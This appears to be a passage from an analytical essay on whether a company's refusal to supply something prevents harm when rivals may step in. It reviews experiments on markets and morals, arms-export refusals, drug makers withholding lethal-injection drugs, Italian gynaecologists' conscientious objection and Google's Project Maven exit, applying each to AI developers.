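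On average, the traders rated cancelling a donation as somewhat inappropriate, and those in the unlimited market were no more forgiving than the others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a clear norm stops people from using the excuse. Perhaps the norm was too mild, or watching others break it repeatedly weakened its influence. Traders in the two markets that allowed each person several trades also underestimated how much their peers cared about the donation. A developer could likewise underestimate its rivals' scruples if it judges them only by what they sell.

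### Whether markets erode morals at all

Much of this research began with a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech. When people decided alone, 45.9% accepted €10 to let a mouse die. In a market with several buyers and sellers, 75.9% of sellers accepted that amount or less. Sellers who bargained with a single buyer were also more likely to accept than people who decided alone. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

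Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that the comparison was flawed because people who decided alone chose once, while the traders bargained over ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would take in any round, so a seller who refused nine times and agreed once counted as willing.

Bartling and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment with 604 people in Zurich to separate the effect of the market from that of repetition. Pairs could share 20 Swiss francs or let the researchers give 60 francs to fund surgery for a leprosy patient in India. In the two market versions, both people bargained over the split. In the other two, one person decided which splits to accept. One version of each type lasted one round and the other lasted ten. The researchers reproduced the original difference but attributed it to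 repetition, finding no evidence that the market itself eroded moral values. In a separate group of 62 people, all but one expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate, which is strong evidence that the choice was a moral one.

Ziegler and colleagues reached a different conclusion even though they gave both groups the same number of rounds. Over four rounds, 59% of people who decided alone accepted a payment no larger than the donation's value to cancel it at least once, compared with 89% of those in the market where each person could make one trade. After a single round the gap was smaller, at 49% compared with 62%, and the evidence for it was weak. Repetition appears to matter in both studies, but whether markets have a separate effect is still disputed.

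That dispute has limited bearing on the replaceability objection. In the Zurich market, either person could save the donation by refusing to agree, so neither could say someone else would take over. But if repetition alone wears people down, a developer that refuses a customer once may find it harder to refuse the fifth time. It could guard against this by writing its refusal into a policy that is hard to change.

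Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, studied the question outside the student laboratory. They recruited a large and varied sample of Germans for online markets, each with about 300 buyers and 300 sellers. Every seller had one coupon. A sale gave the buyer and seller €18 to divide, while an unsold coupon paid for 50 doses of measles vaccine. Most people stayed out of the market.

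This looks much more hopeful than the results from Amsterdam, but the markets differed. The Germans decided only once, and each could trade only one coupon, so one eager seller could not replace everyone who refused. A seller who stayed out might still make room for another who would otherwise have found no buyer. Older people and women were more likely to refuse, which may partly explain why a general sample behaved differently from young students.

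In one version, people could choose to stay out if a certain percentage of the others did too. A significant share did this, so at least some people have thresholds of the kind Granovetter described. Their thresholds were also fairly low, so they didn't need most of the others to refuse. But AI developers have no intermediary like the researchers, who collected everyone's conditions in advance and worked out who would enter, so that nobody had to risk going first.

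In a third version, each trader had an outside observer who could spend up to €3 to punish a trade, and each euro spent took €3 from the trader. Most observers were willing to pay, though they gained nothing from it. Public disapproval might similarly hurt a company that takes over work a rival has refused, but only if people find out about it.

### Excuses about carbon emissions

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested whether simply hearing the excuse changes behaviour. They surveyed a representative sample of 2,414 people in Germany. Each made three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between flying from Munich to Paris for €85, with 180 kilograms of emissions, and taking the train for €110, with 24 kilograms. The others involved apples and T-shirts.

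The products were imaginary, but the researchers gave one choice real consequences for a fifth of the participants. If a participant had picked the flight, they received the €25 it saved. If they had picked the train, the researchers paid a charity to cut emissions by 156 kilograms, the difference between the two trips.

Some participants read only facts, such as that the plane and the train both still had free seats. Others also read a replacement excuse, "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead." A third group read a waste excuse, that the seat might stay empty. A control group read none of this.

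Both excuses led people to choose the more polluting products more often, and the waste excuse had the larger effect. The completed study, included in Holzmann's (2026) dissertation, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, confirms these findings from the earlier draft. People who read an excuse also thought that selfish choices were more common and more acceptable, and they were willing to make one themselves for less money.

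The replacement excuse was false about the real consequences. If the researchers carried out a participant's choice, that person alone decided whether the charity received the money. Yet a sentence about an imaginary passenger changed what people did. A company's staff could be just as receptive to a claim that a rival is ready, which is another reason to ask for the rival's name and a date.

The waste excuse can also arise in AI, since turning away a customer can look like wasting a model the developer has already paid to train. But the developer can often sell the same computing power to someone else, and routinely selling whatever it has already built may encourage it to build more.

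In a separate experiment, Holzmann compared a market with one consumer to a market with two, where the second could buy what the first turned down. Emissions were higher with two consumers. The evidence suggested that this was because the other consumer bought what the first had refused, rather than because people expected to be replaced and gave up. So replacement can undo the effect of a refusal even when nobody uses it as an excuse.

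Participants then voted on a carbon price. Sharing the market lowered support by five percentage points when the revenue went into the general state budget, but not when it went to other uses. So people who can't prevent harm by themselves don't necessarily become more supportive of a rule that binds everyone. Companies that no longer believe refusing alone will help may not turn to legislation either.

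### From participants to companies

The size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. Being in a group of eight raised the share of people who took the money by 13 percentage points in the mouse experiment and 19 in the charity experiment. Removing the limit of three trades raised the share who attempted the least profitable trades by 51 points. Huber, Dreber and colleagues' *Competition and moral behavior* (2023) compared 45 experimental designs on a related question and found that results differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. So no single figure is a good estimate of how often AI companies would use the excuse.

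The experiments show that many people will give up money to avoid doing harm, especially when they think their choice matters. Their willingness falls, often sharply, when they expect someone else to do the harm anyway, although some still refuse. So neither the prospect of profit nor staff disapproval is enough on its own to predict whether a rival will supply a capability.

The researchers' rules largely determined whether refusing could reduce harm in these experiments. In Falk's groups, one person taking the money was enough to cause all of the harm. In the unlimited Amsterdam market, another trader could make the same trade within seconds and cancel an identical donation. In the terms of the earlier worked example, q was 1 and d was practically zero, so the results can't show what a company's refusal achieves when the substitute is slower or weaker.

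Most participants were also anonymous, so they couldn't explain their refusal to the public, attract like-minded staff or persuade a legislature to act. Even in the sequential charity experiment, people saw others' choices but not their reasons. The experiments therefore leave out several ways a well-known developer might influence its rivals. They also leave out retaliation by a powerful customer.

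Finally, someone who turned down €10 lost nothing else, whereas a developer may give up hundreds of millions of dollars, and its executives answer to investors who might not share their scruples. Larger sums could make the excuse more tempting, while public scrutiny could make it harder to use. The harm in the experiments was also clear and easy to measure, but a developer and its customer may disagree about whether a use is harmful.

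## The record of arms exporters that refused to sell

Governments that export weapons have argued for decades about whether refusing a sale matters if another country will make it instead. In October 2016, opposition members of the British parliament called for a halt to arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told them that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries", which would sell with "nothing like the same compunctions", Forces News reported.

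In the terms of the worked example, Johnson forecast a small d and a q above 1. He also told MPs that Britain was leading the diplomatic effort to end the war, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2016). Few countries could have taken Britain's place, because Gulf states look for kinds of equipment that only Britain, France and the United States can provide, a witness told Parliament's Committees on Arms Export Controls. Johnson's forecast therefore depended on what the French and American governments would agree to and how soon their factories could deliver. Britain went on selling, so his forecast was never tested. Other exporters have refused to sell, and the results depended heavily on the weapon.

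### Armed drones

Armed drones are the clearest case of substitution. For years the United States made the most advanced ones but sold them to almost nobody. Its main reason was the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement to stop the spread of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. Its 35 members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The rule covers large drones because in 1987 most drones flew one-way missions, like missiles.

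The Obama administration turned down requests for armed or advanced unarmed drones from Jordan, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz recount in Good Authority. All three then bought armed drones from China, and so did Saudi Arabia. A campaign group has followed what happened next in Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026):

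| Buyer | First Chinese armed drones | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Early 2015 | Only one in working order by 2019; newer Chinese model since |
| UAE | 2015 | Used in Yemen and Libya; Turkish drones from about 2022 |
| Saudi Arabia | Ordered 2014, arrived from 2015 | One down in Yemen soon after deployment; large Turkish order in 2023 |
| Jordan | 2016 | Up for sale within about three years |

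The Chinese drones arrived quickly and, although they often broke down, were an adequate substitute for much of the job. Iraq used them for at least 260 strikes on the Islamic State group before maintenance problems grounded most of them, according to The War Zone's *Only One Of Iraq’s Chinese CH-4B Drones Is Mission Capable*.

According to *Supplier developments, 2018*, by Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), China delivered 10 armed drones in 2009–13 and 153 in 2014–18, to 13 countries. The United States delivered three in the first period and five in the second, all to Britain. The UAE and Saudi Arabia accounted for about 41% of China's drone sales up to 2018, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which draws on SIPRI's database.

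China also attached fewer conditions. Under a 2015 policy, buyers of American drones had to promise to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition if they broke the promise. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a Majalla essay by Horowitz, Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, quotes a retired Chinese general who described it as an advantage that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". The Chinese drones' poor reliability probably reduced the harm and the looser terms probably increased it, but nobody has measured which effect was larger.

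The refusals also changed which countries had drones. In the essay's count, 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven bought them from China, and nine of those were not democracies at the time. The United States supplied one, France. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a statistical study covering 1994 to 2019, found that a country's type of government made no significant difference until 2010. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain armed drones, which the study attributes to China's arrival as an exporter. American restraint still reduced the supply available to democracies that would not or could not buy from China, while the buyers that most worried Washington could buy elsewhere.

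American refusals to sell armed drones probably had most of their effect in the first decade, when buyers had almost no other suppliers. The United States first used armed drones in 2001, and ten years later only Britain and Israel also had them. Low demand and the difficulty of building drones explain some of this slow spread. An analyst who looked only at the years after 2014 would miss the early effect of the refusals.

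Officials eventually accepted the replaceability objection. The first Trump administration eased the rules in 2018, and in July 2020 it began treating selected drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to a less restricted category, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an official as saying this would make the United States "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to ...".

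The 2020 change did not win the market back. China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones between 2018 and September 2023, according to the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%. Turkish drones had done well in several wars, and Turkey delivered them quickly. According to Drone Wars, 24 countries have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

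CNAS blames American restraint for the rise of Chinese and Turkish drone exporters. That is plausible, but China and Turkey had their own reasons to build drones and might have undercut American prices anyway. The United States also stayed cautious after 2020. The Biden administration paused a sale to the UAE in 2021, and by September 2022 the UAE had 20 Turkish drones, according to Turkish sources.

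Still, the buyers don't seem to consider the substitutes equal. The UAE has kept asking for American Reaper drones, and Saudi Arabia requested more than 100 of them in 2025, after a decade of flying Chinese ones. A refusal can keep the best version of a technology from a customer long after competitors have started supplying a weaker one.

US restraint also did not become a wider norm. According to SIPRI, no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones. The United States was not well placed to start one, because it was carrying out thousands of drone strikes itself. It refused to sell to control who had the weapon, which gave other exporters little reason to think selling it was wrong.

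### Landmines

The best example of a refusal that others copied is the United States moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines. The United States exported over 5.6 million of these mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992, according to Human Rights Watch. President George H. W. Bush signed the moratorium in October 1992, and the following year the United States sponsored a United Nations resolution that urged other countries to do the same.

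In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to pass a law on the use, production and sale of anti-personnel mines. Several European countries followed and destroyed their stockpiles. France, Switzerland and Canada announced moratoria that covered use as well as exports, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. When UN talks in Vienna and Geneva failed to produce a ban, Canada organised separate negotiations that led to the Ottawa treaty in 1997.

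The spread of support for a landmine ban looks like one of Granovetter's cascades. Only four states had supported language calling for a complete ban at the UN conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. By the end of 1997, 122 states had signed a treaty banning landmines.

But the American moratorium may not be the reason the other governments acted. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, also began in October 1992 and put pressure on all of them. Such organisations persuaded France to ask for the UN conference, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Anti-personnel landmines*, and parts of the treaty came from the campaign's draft. If the campaign would have moved each government anyway, the same sequence could have occurred without the moratorium.

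The United States gave up exporting mines but kept its own, and it never joined the treaty. Belgium and Canada have a better claim to have led the countries that banned mines altogether, because those countries went further than the United States. In 1995 Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the moratorium, was still describing the UN conference as an "opportunity for U.S. leadership", according to the Congressional Record.

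The order in which policies changed is the best evidence that the first move mattered. The EU consortium describes a gradual shift from export bans to moratoria on use and then to complete domestic bans. An export ban was an easy first step, and the American one gave campaigners a precedent from a major military power. The American ban probably brought the treaty forward, though nobody knows by how much. It seems likely that there would have been a treaty without it, because many governments soon went further than the United States.

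Mines are cheap, so the United States lost little revenue from the moratorium. The low price made the moratorium a weak signal of commitment, but easy for other governments to copy.

Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Ottawa Treaty, so there were still manufacturers outside it. The treaty had 162 members by August 2025, according to the *Ottawa Treaty* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland completed their withdrawals between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which has not complied with the treaty while fighting Russia, also announced plans to leave.

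All five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty border Russia, which has used mines in Ukraine. That shared threat explains their leaving within three months of each other at least as well as imitation does. The norm lasted more than 25 years in countries that felt safe, but it gave way where a government thought an enemy's mines put it at a disadvantage. Governments often say that a rival's military AI would put them at a similar disadvantage.

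### Saudi Arabia and the German parts

Fighter aircraft are harder to replace than drones or mines because they need parts and maintenance for decades. From early 2016 several European countries restricted arms sales to Saudi Arabia over the war in Yemen. Germany, the largest exporter to do so, joined them in November 2018, a few weeks after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Wezeman and colleagues report that Saudi Arabia took only 3.2% of Germany's arms exports, compared with 44% of Britain's. Germany's main unfinished Saudi order was for patrol boats.

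Germany also stopped supplying parts for weapons that other countries assembled. It makes the Eurofighter Typhoon jointly with Britain, Italy and Spain, and Britain was hoping to sell 48 more to Saudi Arabia. Johnson's successor, Jeremy Hunt, complained in a letter to Berlin that British firms would be unable to fulfil contracts for the Typhoon and the older Tornado, according to DW's *Germany rebuffs UK over Saudi arms exports*. TRT World reported that the freeze also affected parts for 72 Typhoons that Saudi Arabia already had. It held up Meteor missiles too, because their warheads and propulsion systems come from Germany (Hathalyoum's *German halt in Saudi arms sales hurting UK industry*).

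In 2016 a British foreign secretary said that other countries would rapidly fill any gap Britain left in arms supplies, and in 2019 his successor complained about a gap that Britain could not fill. Both statements can be true, because a customer can buy a different aircraft from another country, but only the existing supplier can quickly provide a certified part for the aircraft the customer already flies.

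Germany urged other countries to stop selling arms to Saudi Arabia too, but few of its partners sympathised. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the idea "pure demagoguery", according to Shephard Media's *Germany under fire for Saudi arms export ban*. Under this pressure, Germany partly relaxed the ban in 2019. Its partners could keep supplying weapons if Saudi Arabia did not use them in Yemen and the partners delivered no new, fully assembled weapons, according to SLDinfo's *Germany’s Embargo on Saudi Arabia and the Limits of European Arms Cooperation* (2019). In 2022 Germany approved €36 million of equipment and ammunition for Typhoons and Tornados, DW reported. In January 2024 it dropped its objection to the sale of the 48 Typhoons.

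By then the sale had been stuck for about five years, and it may not have recovered. According to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), Britain had only 20 combat aircraft on order or preselected for export to all countries combined at the end of 2025. Germany's refusal delayed a particular weapon for longer than almost any other refusal described here. Germany was only one of four partners, but it effectively had a veto because the aircraft could not fly without its parts.

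Whether the refusal protected anyone in Yemen is much less certain. The air war continued until a truce in April 2022. Saudi Arabia had received 56 American F-15 fighters in 2014–18 and had another 98 on order, so it could fight without new Typhoons. Weapons a customer already owns can substitute immediately for those it is refused. The shortage of parts may have grounded some Typhoons, but Saudi Arabia still had a large American fleet.

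SIPRI's latest figures are weak evidence both that the United States replaced the missing Typhoons and that refusals worked. The United States supplied 77% of Saudi Arabia's major arms imports in 2021–25, Spain 9.5% and France 4.6%. Although the American deliveries included 45 combat aircraft, Saudi Arabia had ordered many F-15s before Germany refused and would probably have received them anyway. Its total arms imports fell by 31% from the previous five years, but arms imports rise and fall as large orders begin and end.

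The United States had much more power over the Saudi air force than Germany did, but used less of it. A bill to stop American arms transfers failed in 2018. President Biden suspended sales of offensive weapons in 2021 and resumed them in 2024. If the largest supplier to a fleet refuses to maintain it, the customer may need many years and a great deal of money to replace the fleet.

Germany's veto strained its relations with other manufacturers. Hunt estimated that the halt would cost German defence firms €2.3 billion in revenue by 2026. France and Germany, which were planning a new tank and a new combat aircraft together, began to argue over who would control exports. Once a supplier has used its veto, its partners have a reason to avoid its parts when they design their next product.

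### Agreements between exporters

An exporter that expects competitors to make the sales it refuses can ask them to hold back too. President Jimmy Carter tried this in 1977. He announced that the United States would sell fewer weapons to countries outside its main alliances and acknowledged that lasting cuts in the arms trade would require other exporters to cooperate.

American and Soviet officials met four times between December 1977 and December 1978 to discuss limiting arms sales. They made some progress on general principles and then had to decide which regions to start with. The Americans proposed Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The Soviet side also wanted to discuss western and eastern Asia, where Iran and South Korea were buying American weapons and where the United States was about to establish full relations with China. The White House told its negotiators not to discuss those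 regions. The fourth and last meeting ended without agreement. Britain and France had stayed out of the talks, waiting to see what the two larger exporters would do.

The two governments negotiating were each willing to give up sales that mattered little to them, but not sales that tied important allies to them. That, rather than the number of suppliers, was the problem. AI developers might run into it too. They could easily agree to refuse uses that none of them sells, but doing so would prevent very little.

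A powerful government can also punish customers who buy the substitute. A 2017 American law lets the United States penalise countries that buy Russian weapons. The Philippines chose American helicopters in 2018 over cheaper Russian ones, partly because it expected sanctions to block its payments. Turkey went ahead with a Russian air defence system even though the United States suspended deliveries of F-35 fighters to the country. Such threats can lower the substitution rate, but no AI company can make them.

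### What embargo studies measure

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones, so researchers have looked for patterns across many arms embargoes. In an embargo, a group of countries agrees to stop selling arms to a target.

The political scientist Jennifer Erickson compared governments' arms exports to countries under embargo with their exports to other countries between 1981 and 2004. She found that governments that had imposed an embargo did, on average, sell less to its target, which contradicts the common belief that embargoes are mostly symbolic. We can't infer from this how much the targets went without, since they could turn to countries outside the embargo or to smugglers.

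Illegal arms sales don't appear in official statistics, so the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara looked for them by studying share prices. When fighting suddenly gets worse in a country under embargo, a company that obeys the law gains nothing, and may lose because the embargo will probably last longer. A company that secretly sells there can expect more business, so its share price should rise if some investors know about the sales.

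The study found no significant average reaction in arms makers' share prices. But share prices rose for companies from countries where breaking an embargo carries a lower legal and reputational risk. This suggests that the least scrupulous suppliers took some of the business that others gave up. The evidence is indirect, since a worsening war could also raise legal demand for weapons in neighbouring countries. The study also can't show how many weapons got through.

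Both kinds of research face a selection problem because governments usually impose embargoes during wars, when demand for weapons is highest. Suppose a country imports 100 units of weapons a year in peacetime and would import 200 in wartime. War breaks out, other countries impose an embargo, and imports come to 120. The embargo cut imports by 40% from what they would have been, but a comparison with the previous year would show a 20% rise and suggest that the embargo failed.

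Selection bias can also make embargoes look more effective than they are. Governments agree to them more readily when they have few sales to lose, so some of the restraint would have happened anyway. The same bias affects lone refusals. Germany stopped selling to a customer that took 3.2% of its arms exports, while Britain, which had far more to lose, kept selling.

### How closely AI resembles the arms trade

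A few suppliers dominate the arms trade, as they do frontier AI. Five countries accounted for 70% of major arms exports in 2021–25, according to George and colleagues. Some buyers also rule out suppliers for political reasons. India, Australia, South Korea and nearly all of Europe are very unlikely to buy Chinese weapons, and a Western military would presumably be just as reluctant to run its classified work on a Chinese company's model. A government with such limits may have only a handful of acceptable suppliers, so each refusal matters more. But China's drone sales show how quickly refusals come to matter less once a new supplier is good enough for customers who are less particular about where they buy.

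A chipmaker might be able to hold up an AI system much as Germany held up exports of the Typhoon fighter. The model's developer has less of this power if its customer can switch to another model. That switch takes weeks or months, whereas an air force that changes its fighters has to retrain pilots and rebuild its workshops.

The largest difference between supplying arms and supplying AI is production. A factory may need years to build 48 fighters, and a competitor's order book may already be full, whereas a rival AI developer can supply a model it has already trained. Replacement delays in the aircraft trade are therefore much longer than those to expect with an AI contract. Drones are a closer comparison, since Azerbaijan ordered Turkish ones in June 2020 and was using them in a war that autumn.

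An AI developer that keeps a model on its own servers has more control than an arms exporter over what it has already supplied. The developer can shut off the model the same day, while an exporter that withholds spare parts has to wait for the old ones to wear out. An open-weight model is more like a landmine, which stays dangerous whatever its maker later decides. Deminers in at least 29 countries have found American-made mines, and presumably found some of them long after the United States stopped exporting mines.

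Rules against particular uses of AI will also be harder to write and check than the Ottawa treaty, which bans a class of object, mines, that governments can count and destroy. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance would apply to one use of a product that customers also use for office work. Armed drones pose a similar problem, because one country may use an aircraft to patrol its coast and another may use the same model to bomb a market.

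Arms exporters are governments, or companies that need a government's licence. When Germany refused, German companies had to obey, and critics could argue with the government but not replace it. An AI company that refuses its own government has no such authority. The government can buy from a domestic competitor, change the law or put pressure on the company, so the company's refusal may only start a dispute, while a state's would be settled policy.

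## Companies and doctors that withdrew a product or service

A company or a doctor can withdraw only their own work, unlike a government that refuses an arms sale. Drug makers, gynaecologists and technology companies have all done this, with very different results.

### Drugs for lethal injection

Most American executions are by lethal injection, and for decades most states used the same three drugs. Sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, a second drug caused paralysis and a third stopped the heart. Hospira was the country's only supplier of thiopental, according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. Hospira stopped making the drug in January 2011 under pressure from the government of Italy, where its plant was, according to The Week's *The executioners' lament*.

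Losing the only supplier delayed most states by months rather than years. Oklahoma had already switched to pentobarbital, another sedative, in December 2010, and Texas followed in May 2011. But pentobarbital also came mainly from one company, Lundbeck of Denmark, which restricted distribution in July 2011 to keep it out of prisons. The European Union put both drugs under export control that December. That month Lundbeck also sold its American rights to pentobarbital to Akorn, which kept the restrictions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection*.

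Texas and several other states then bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Florida, Ohio and Oklahoma turned to midazolam, a weaker sedative. Many states also passed laws to hide their suppliers' names. Robert Dunham of the Death Penalty Information Center explained in The Intercept's *Pfizer's death penalty ban highlights the black market in execution drugs* (2016) that these laws kept manufacturers from learning how prisons got their products. Virginia, for example, obtained two Mylan drugs through a large wholesaler, the center reported.

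By May 2016, when Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs for executions, more than 20 other drug companies had already done so. Pfizer had bought Hospira, and its decision closed the last major American source for the drug combinations that more than 20 states used, but it mattered little to the few states that used a single drug, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*. Prisons buy so little of these drugs that the companies gave up almost no revenue, which helps explain why so many restricted sales.

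A drug manufacturer has more power over a state that also needs its drugs to treat patients. In 2013 Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, a common hospital anaesthetic that came mostly from Europe. The state already had the drug, but the governor called off the execution because the European Union might have restricted exports and left hospitals short. Ohio's governor later postponed executions, saying that drug companies might otherwise stop selling to state agencies that care for patients.

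It is harder to tell whether the shortages reduced executions overall. The number fell from 98 in 1999 to 18 in 2022, and company opposition halted executions in many states, according to Truthout's *States try to hide their execution methods as drugmakers hinder lethal injection*. But the number had already dropped to 46 by 2010, before Hospira stopped production. Texas never lacked a supply for long, yet its executions fell 71% between 2010 and 2022, from 17 to five, while those in the rest of the country fell 55%, from 29 to 13. If shortages had been the main cause, Texas would probably have had the smaller fall. The decline was probably due mostly to the courts and to juries imposing far fewer death sentences.

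Politics also explains much of the later rise in executions. The United States carried out 47 in 2025, the most since 2009, and 19 of them were in Florida. Florida had executed one person in 2024, although it had drugs in both years. The number rose because the governor signed more death warrants.

The shortages had a clearer effect in particular states. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024. Its drugs expired in 2013, and it resumed executions after passing a law that concealed its suppliers. Indiana went from 2009 to 2024 without an execution and then spent $900,000 on pentobarbital. The same companies' refusals delayed replacement drugs by months in Texas and by more than ten years in South Carolina. Some of the gaps have other causes. Pharmaceutical Technology notes that Oklahoma's six-year pause followed flawed executions in 2014 and 2015, including one in which staff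 used the wrong drug.

Opponents of the death penalty may also have made some executions worse. Boynton (2025), in *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions*, attributes a trend towards less humane methods partly to their success. In 2014 an Arizona prisoner took almost two hours to die after 15 doses of midazolam and a painkiller. Denno (2014), who studied over 300 court cases, found that states kept changing their methods, sometimes from one execution to the next. Scarcity can also lead a user to act sooner, as in 2017, when Arkansas executed four men in eight days because its midazolam was about to expire.

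Lethal injections also went wrong for reasons other than the substitute drugs. Reprieve's *Lethal injection in the modern era* (2024) examined 1,407 completed or attempted lethal injections and found botched ones with thiopental, pentobarbital and midazolam. Reprieve led the campaign to cut off the drugs, so it has a reason to play down the harm from substitutes. But the political scientist Austin Sarat had already estimated that about 7% of lethal injections up to 2010 went wrong. And when Clayton Lockett died in Oklahoma 43 minutes after his execution began in 2014, state investigators mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line.

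Some states eventually replaced the drugs with nitrogen, which suffocates the prisoner. Alabama used it first, in January 2024, on Kenneth Smith, who had survived an attempted injection in 2022 because staff couldn't find a vein. A shortage of drugs was therefore not the immediate reason for using nitrogen there, but it was more clearly the reason in Louisiana, which had executed nobody for 15 years before it used nitrogen in March 2025. Three of the largest American makers of medical nitrogen refused to supply it for executions. But nitrogen makes up most of the air and many companies sell it, so their refusal had little chance of preventing its use.

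The drug companies' refusals let some prisoners live years longer, and a few may have left death row in that time. Other prisoners died more painfully than they would have with the original drugs. Whether the refusals did good on balance depends on how one weighs these effects against each other.

### Gynaecologists in Italy

Most gynaecologists in Italy refuse to perform abortions. The 1978 law that legalised abortion lets medical staff register as conscientious objectors and does not require them to refer the patient to a colleague. In 2016, 71% of gynaecologists were objectors, with regional rates ranging from 18% in the Aosta Valley to 97% in Molise. Only 60% of hospitals with a suitable ward offered abortions. Italy provides unusually good evidence of what many simultaneous refusals do, because the government records both the objectors and the abortions.

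Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini (2020), in *The impact of gynecologists’ conscientious objection on abortion access*, analysed regional figures and more than a million individual records from 2002 to 2016. They measured each region's net outflow, the number of residents who had an abortion elsewhere minus the number of outsiders who came in for one, as a percentage of the abortions performed in the region. The average was 3%. When the share of gynecologists who objected was 10 percentage points higher, the net outflow was 2.1 points higher, after adjusting for income, religion and several other differences.

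Some women travel for better hospitals rather than because local doctors object. When the researchers also allowed for how many women left the region to give birth, the effect shrank to 1.5 points. When the share of doctors who objected was 10 points higher, the share of women who waited over four weeks after receiving the necessary certificate was also 0.6 points higher. *Conscientious objection and waiting time for voluntary abortion in Italy* (Bo, Zotti and Charrier, 2015) had earlier linked waiting times to the extra work that falls on the doctors who don't object.

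The effect depended heavily on regional income. In the poorest regions, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of doctors who objected was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points in the net outflow of women to other regions. Autorino and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero in regions where income exceeded €31,000 a head. Abortion is free in Italy, but travelling to another region isn't, so the women with the least money faced the largest obstacle. Refusals by AI developers might likewise most affect users who can't afford an alternative, whether or not those are the dangerous users.

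The remaining doctors did much of the work that the objectors refused. In some regions each of them performed one abortion a week or fewer, and the health ministry argues that there are enough of them. In Molise the average was nine a week. According to activists quoted by Worldcrunch, the service at Annunziata hospital was still faltering more than six months after the only gynaecologist willing to perform abortions resigned. Losing one doctor had this effect only because all the others there had already refused.

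Refusals can also spread without anyone changing their moral views. As more doctors refuse to perform abortions, the remaining doctors perform more of them and may miss out on other work and promotion, which gives them a reason to register as objectors too. The share of objectors rose from below 60% in 2002 to over 70%, then fell to 64.6% by 2020. AI companies face the opposite incentive, because a company that keeps supplying a lucrative use gains from each rival that stops.

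Nobody knows whether the objectors prevented any abortions. The records include only women who had abortions in Italy, not those who gave birth instead or went abroad. Several American studies found fewer abortions among women who lived further from a provider, although one found that supply affected where women had abortions but not whether they had them. Italy's abortion rate fell while objection was spreading, but it had been falling since the early 1980s.

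### Google and Project Maven

Google's exit from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, was the best-known refusal by an AI company before 2026. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract in the spring of 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

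The Pentagon therefore had nine months to find a successor, and it found several. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, had taken a leading role by the end of 2019, and Amazon and Microsoft also won Maven work. Google told its staff that the new contractor might run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which later also ran Anthropic's Claude. A year after the award, the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion. There is no public sign that Google's exit slowed the programme, although secrecy could hide a delay of a few months.

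Google's main competitors did not follow. In October 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that his company would keep supplying the US military. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, warned that the country would be in trouble if large technology companies refused to work with the Defense Department. Both companies were then competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google dropped out the same month, citing its principles, but it also admitted that it lacked some of the required security approvals, so it may have had little chance of winning.

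Google's exit may have had some effect on the Pentagon, which adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, probably partly to reassure technology companies and their staff. But the principles did not rule out the kind of work Google's employees had objected to.

Google gradually gave up its restraint. In 2022 it joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with Israel, so staff pressure no longer had the effect it had in 2018. In February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The pledge had lasted more than six years after the protest that led to it, but it depended on the continued support of Google's leaders.

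### Face recognition for the police

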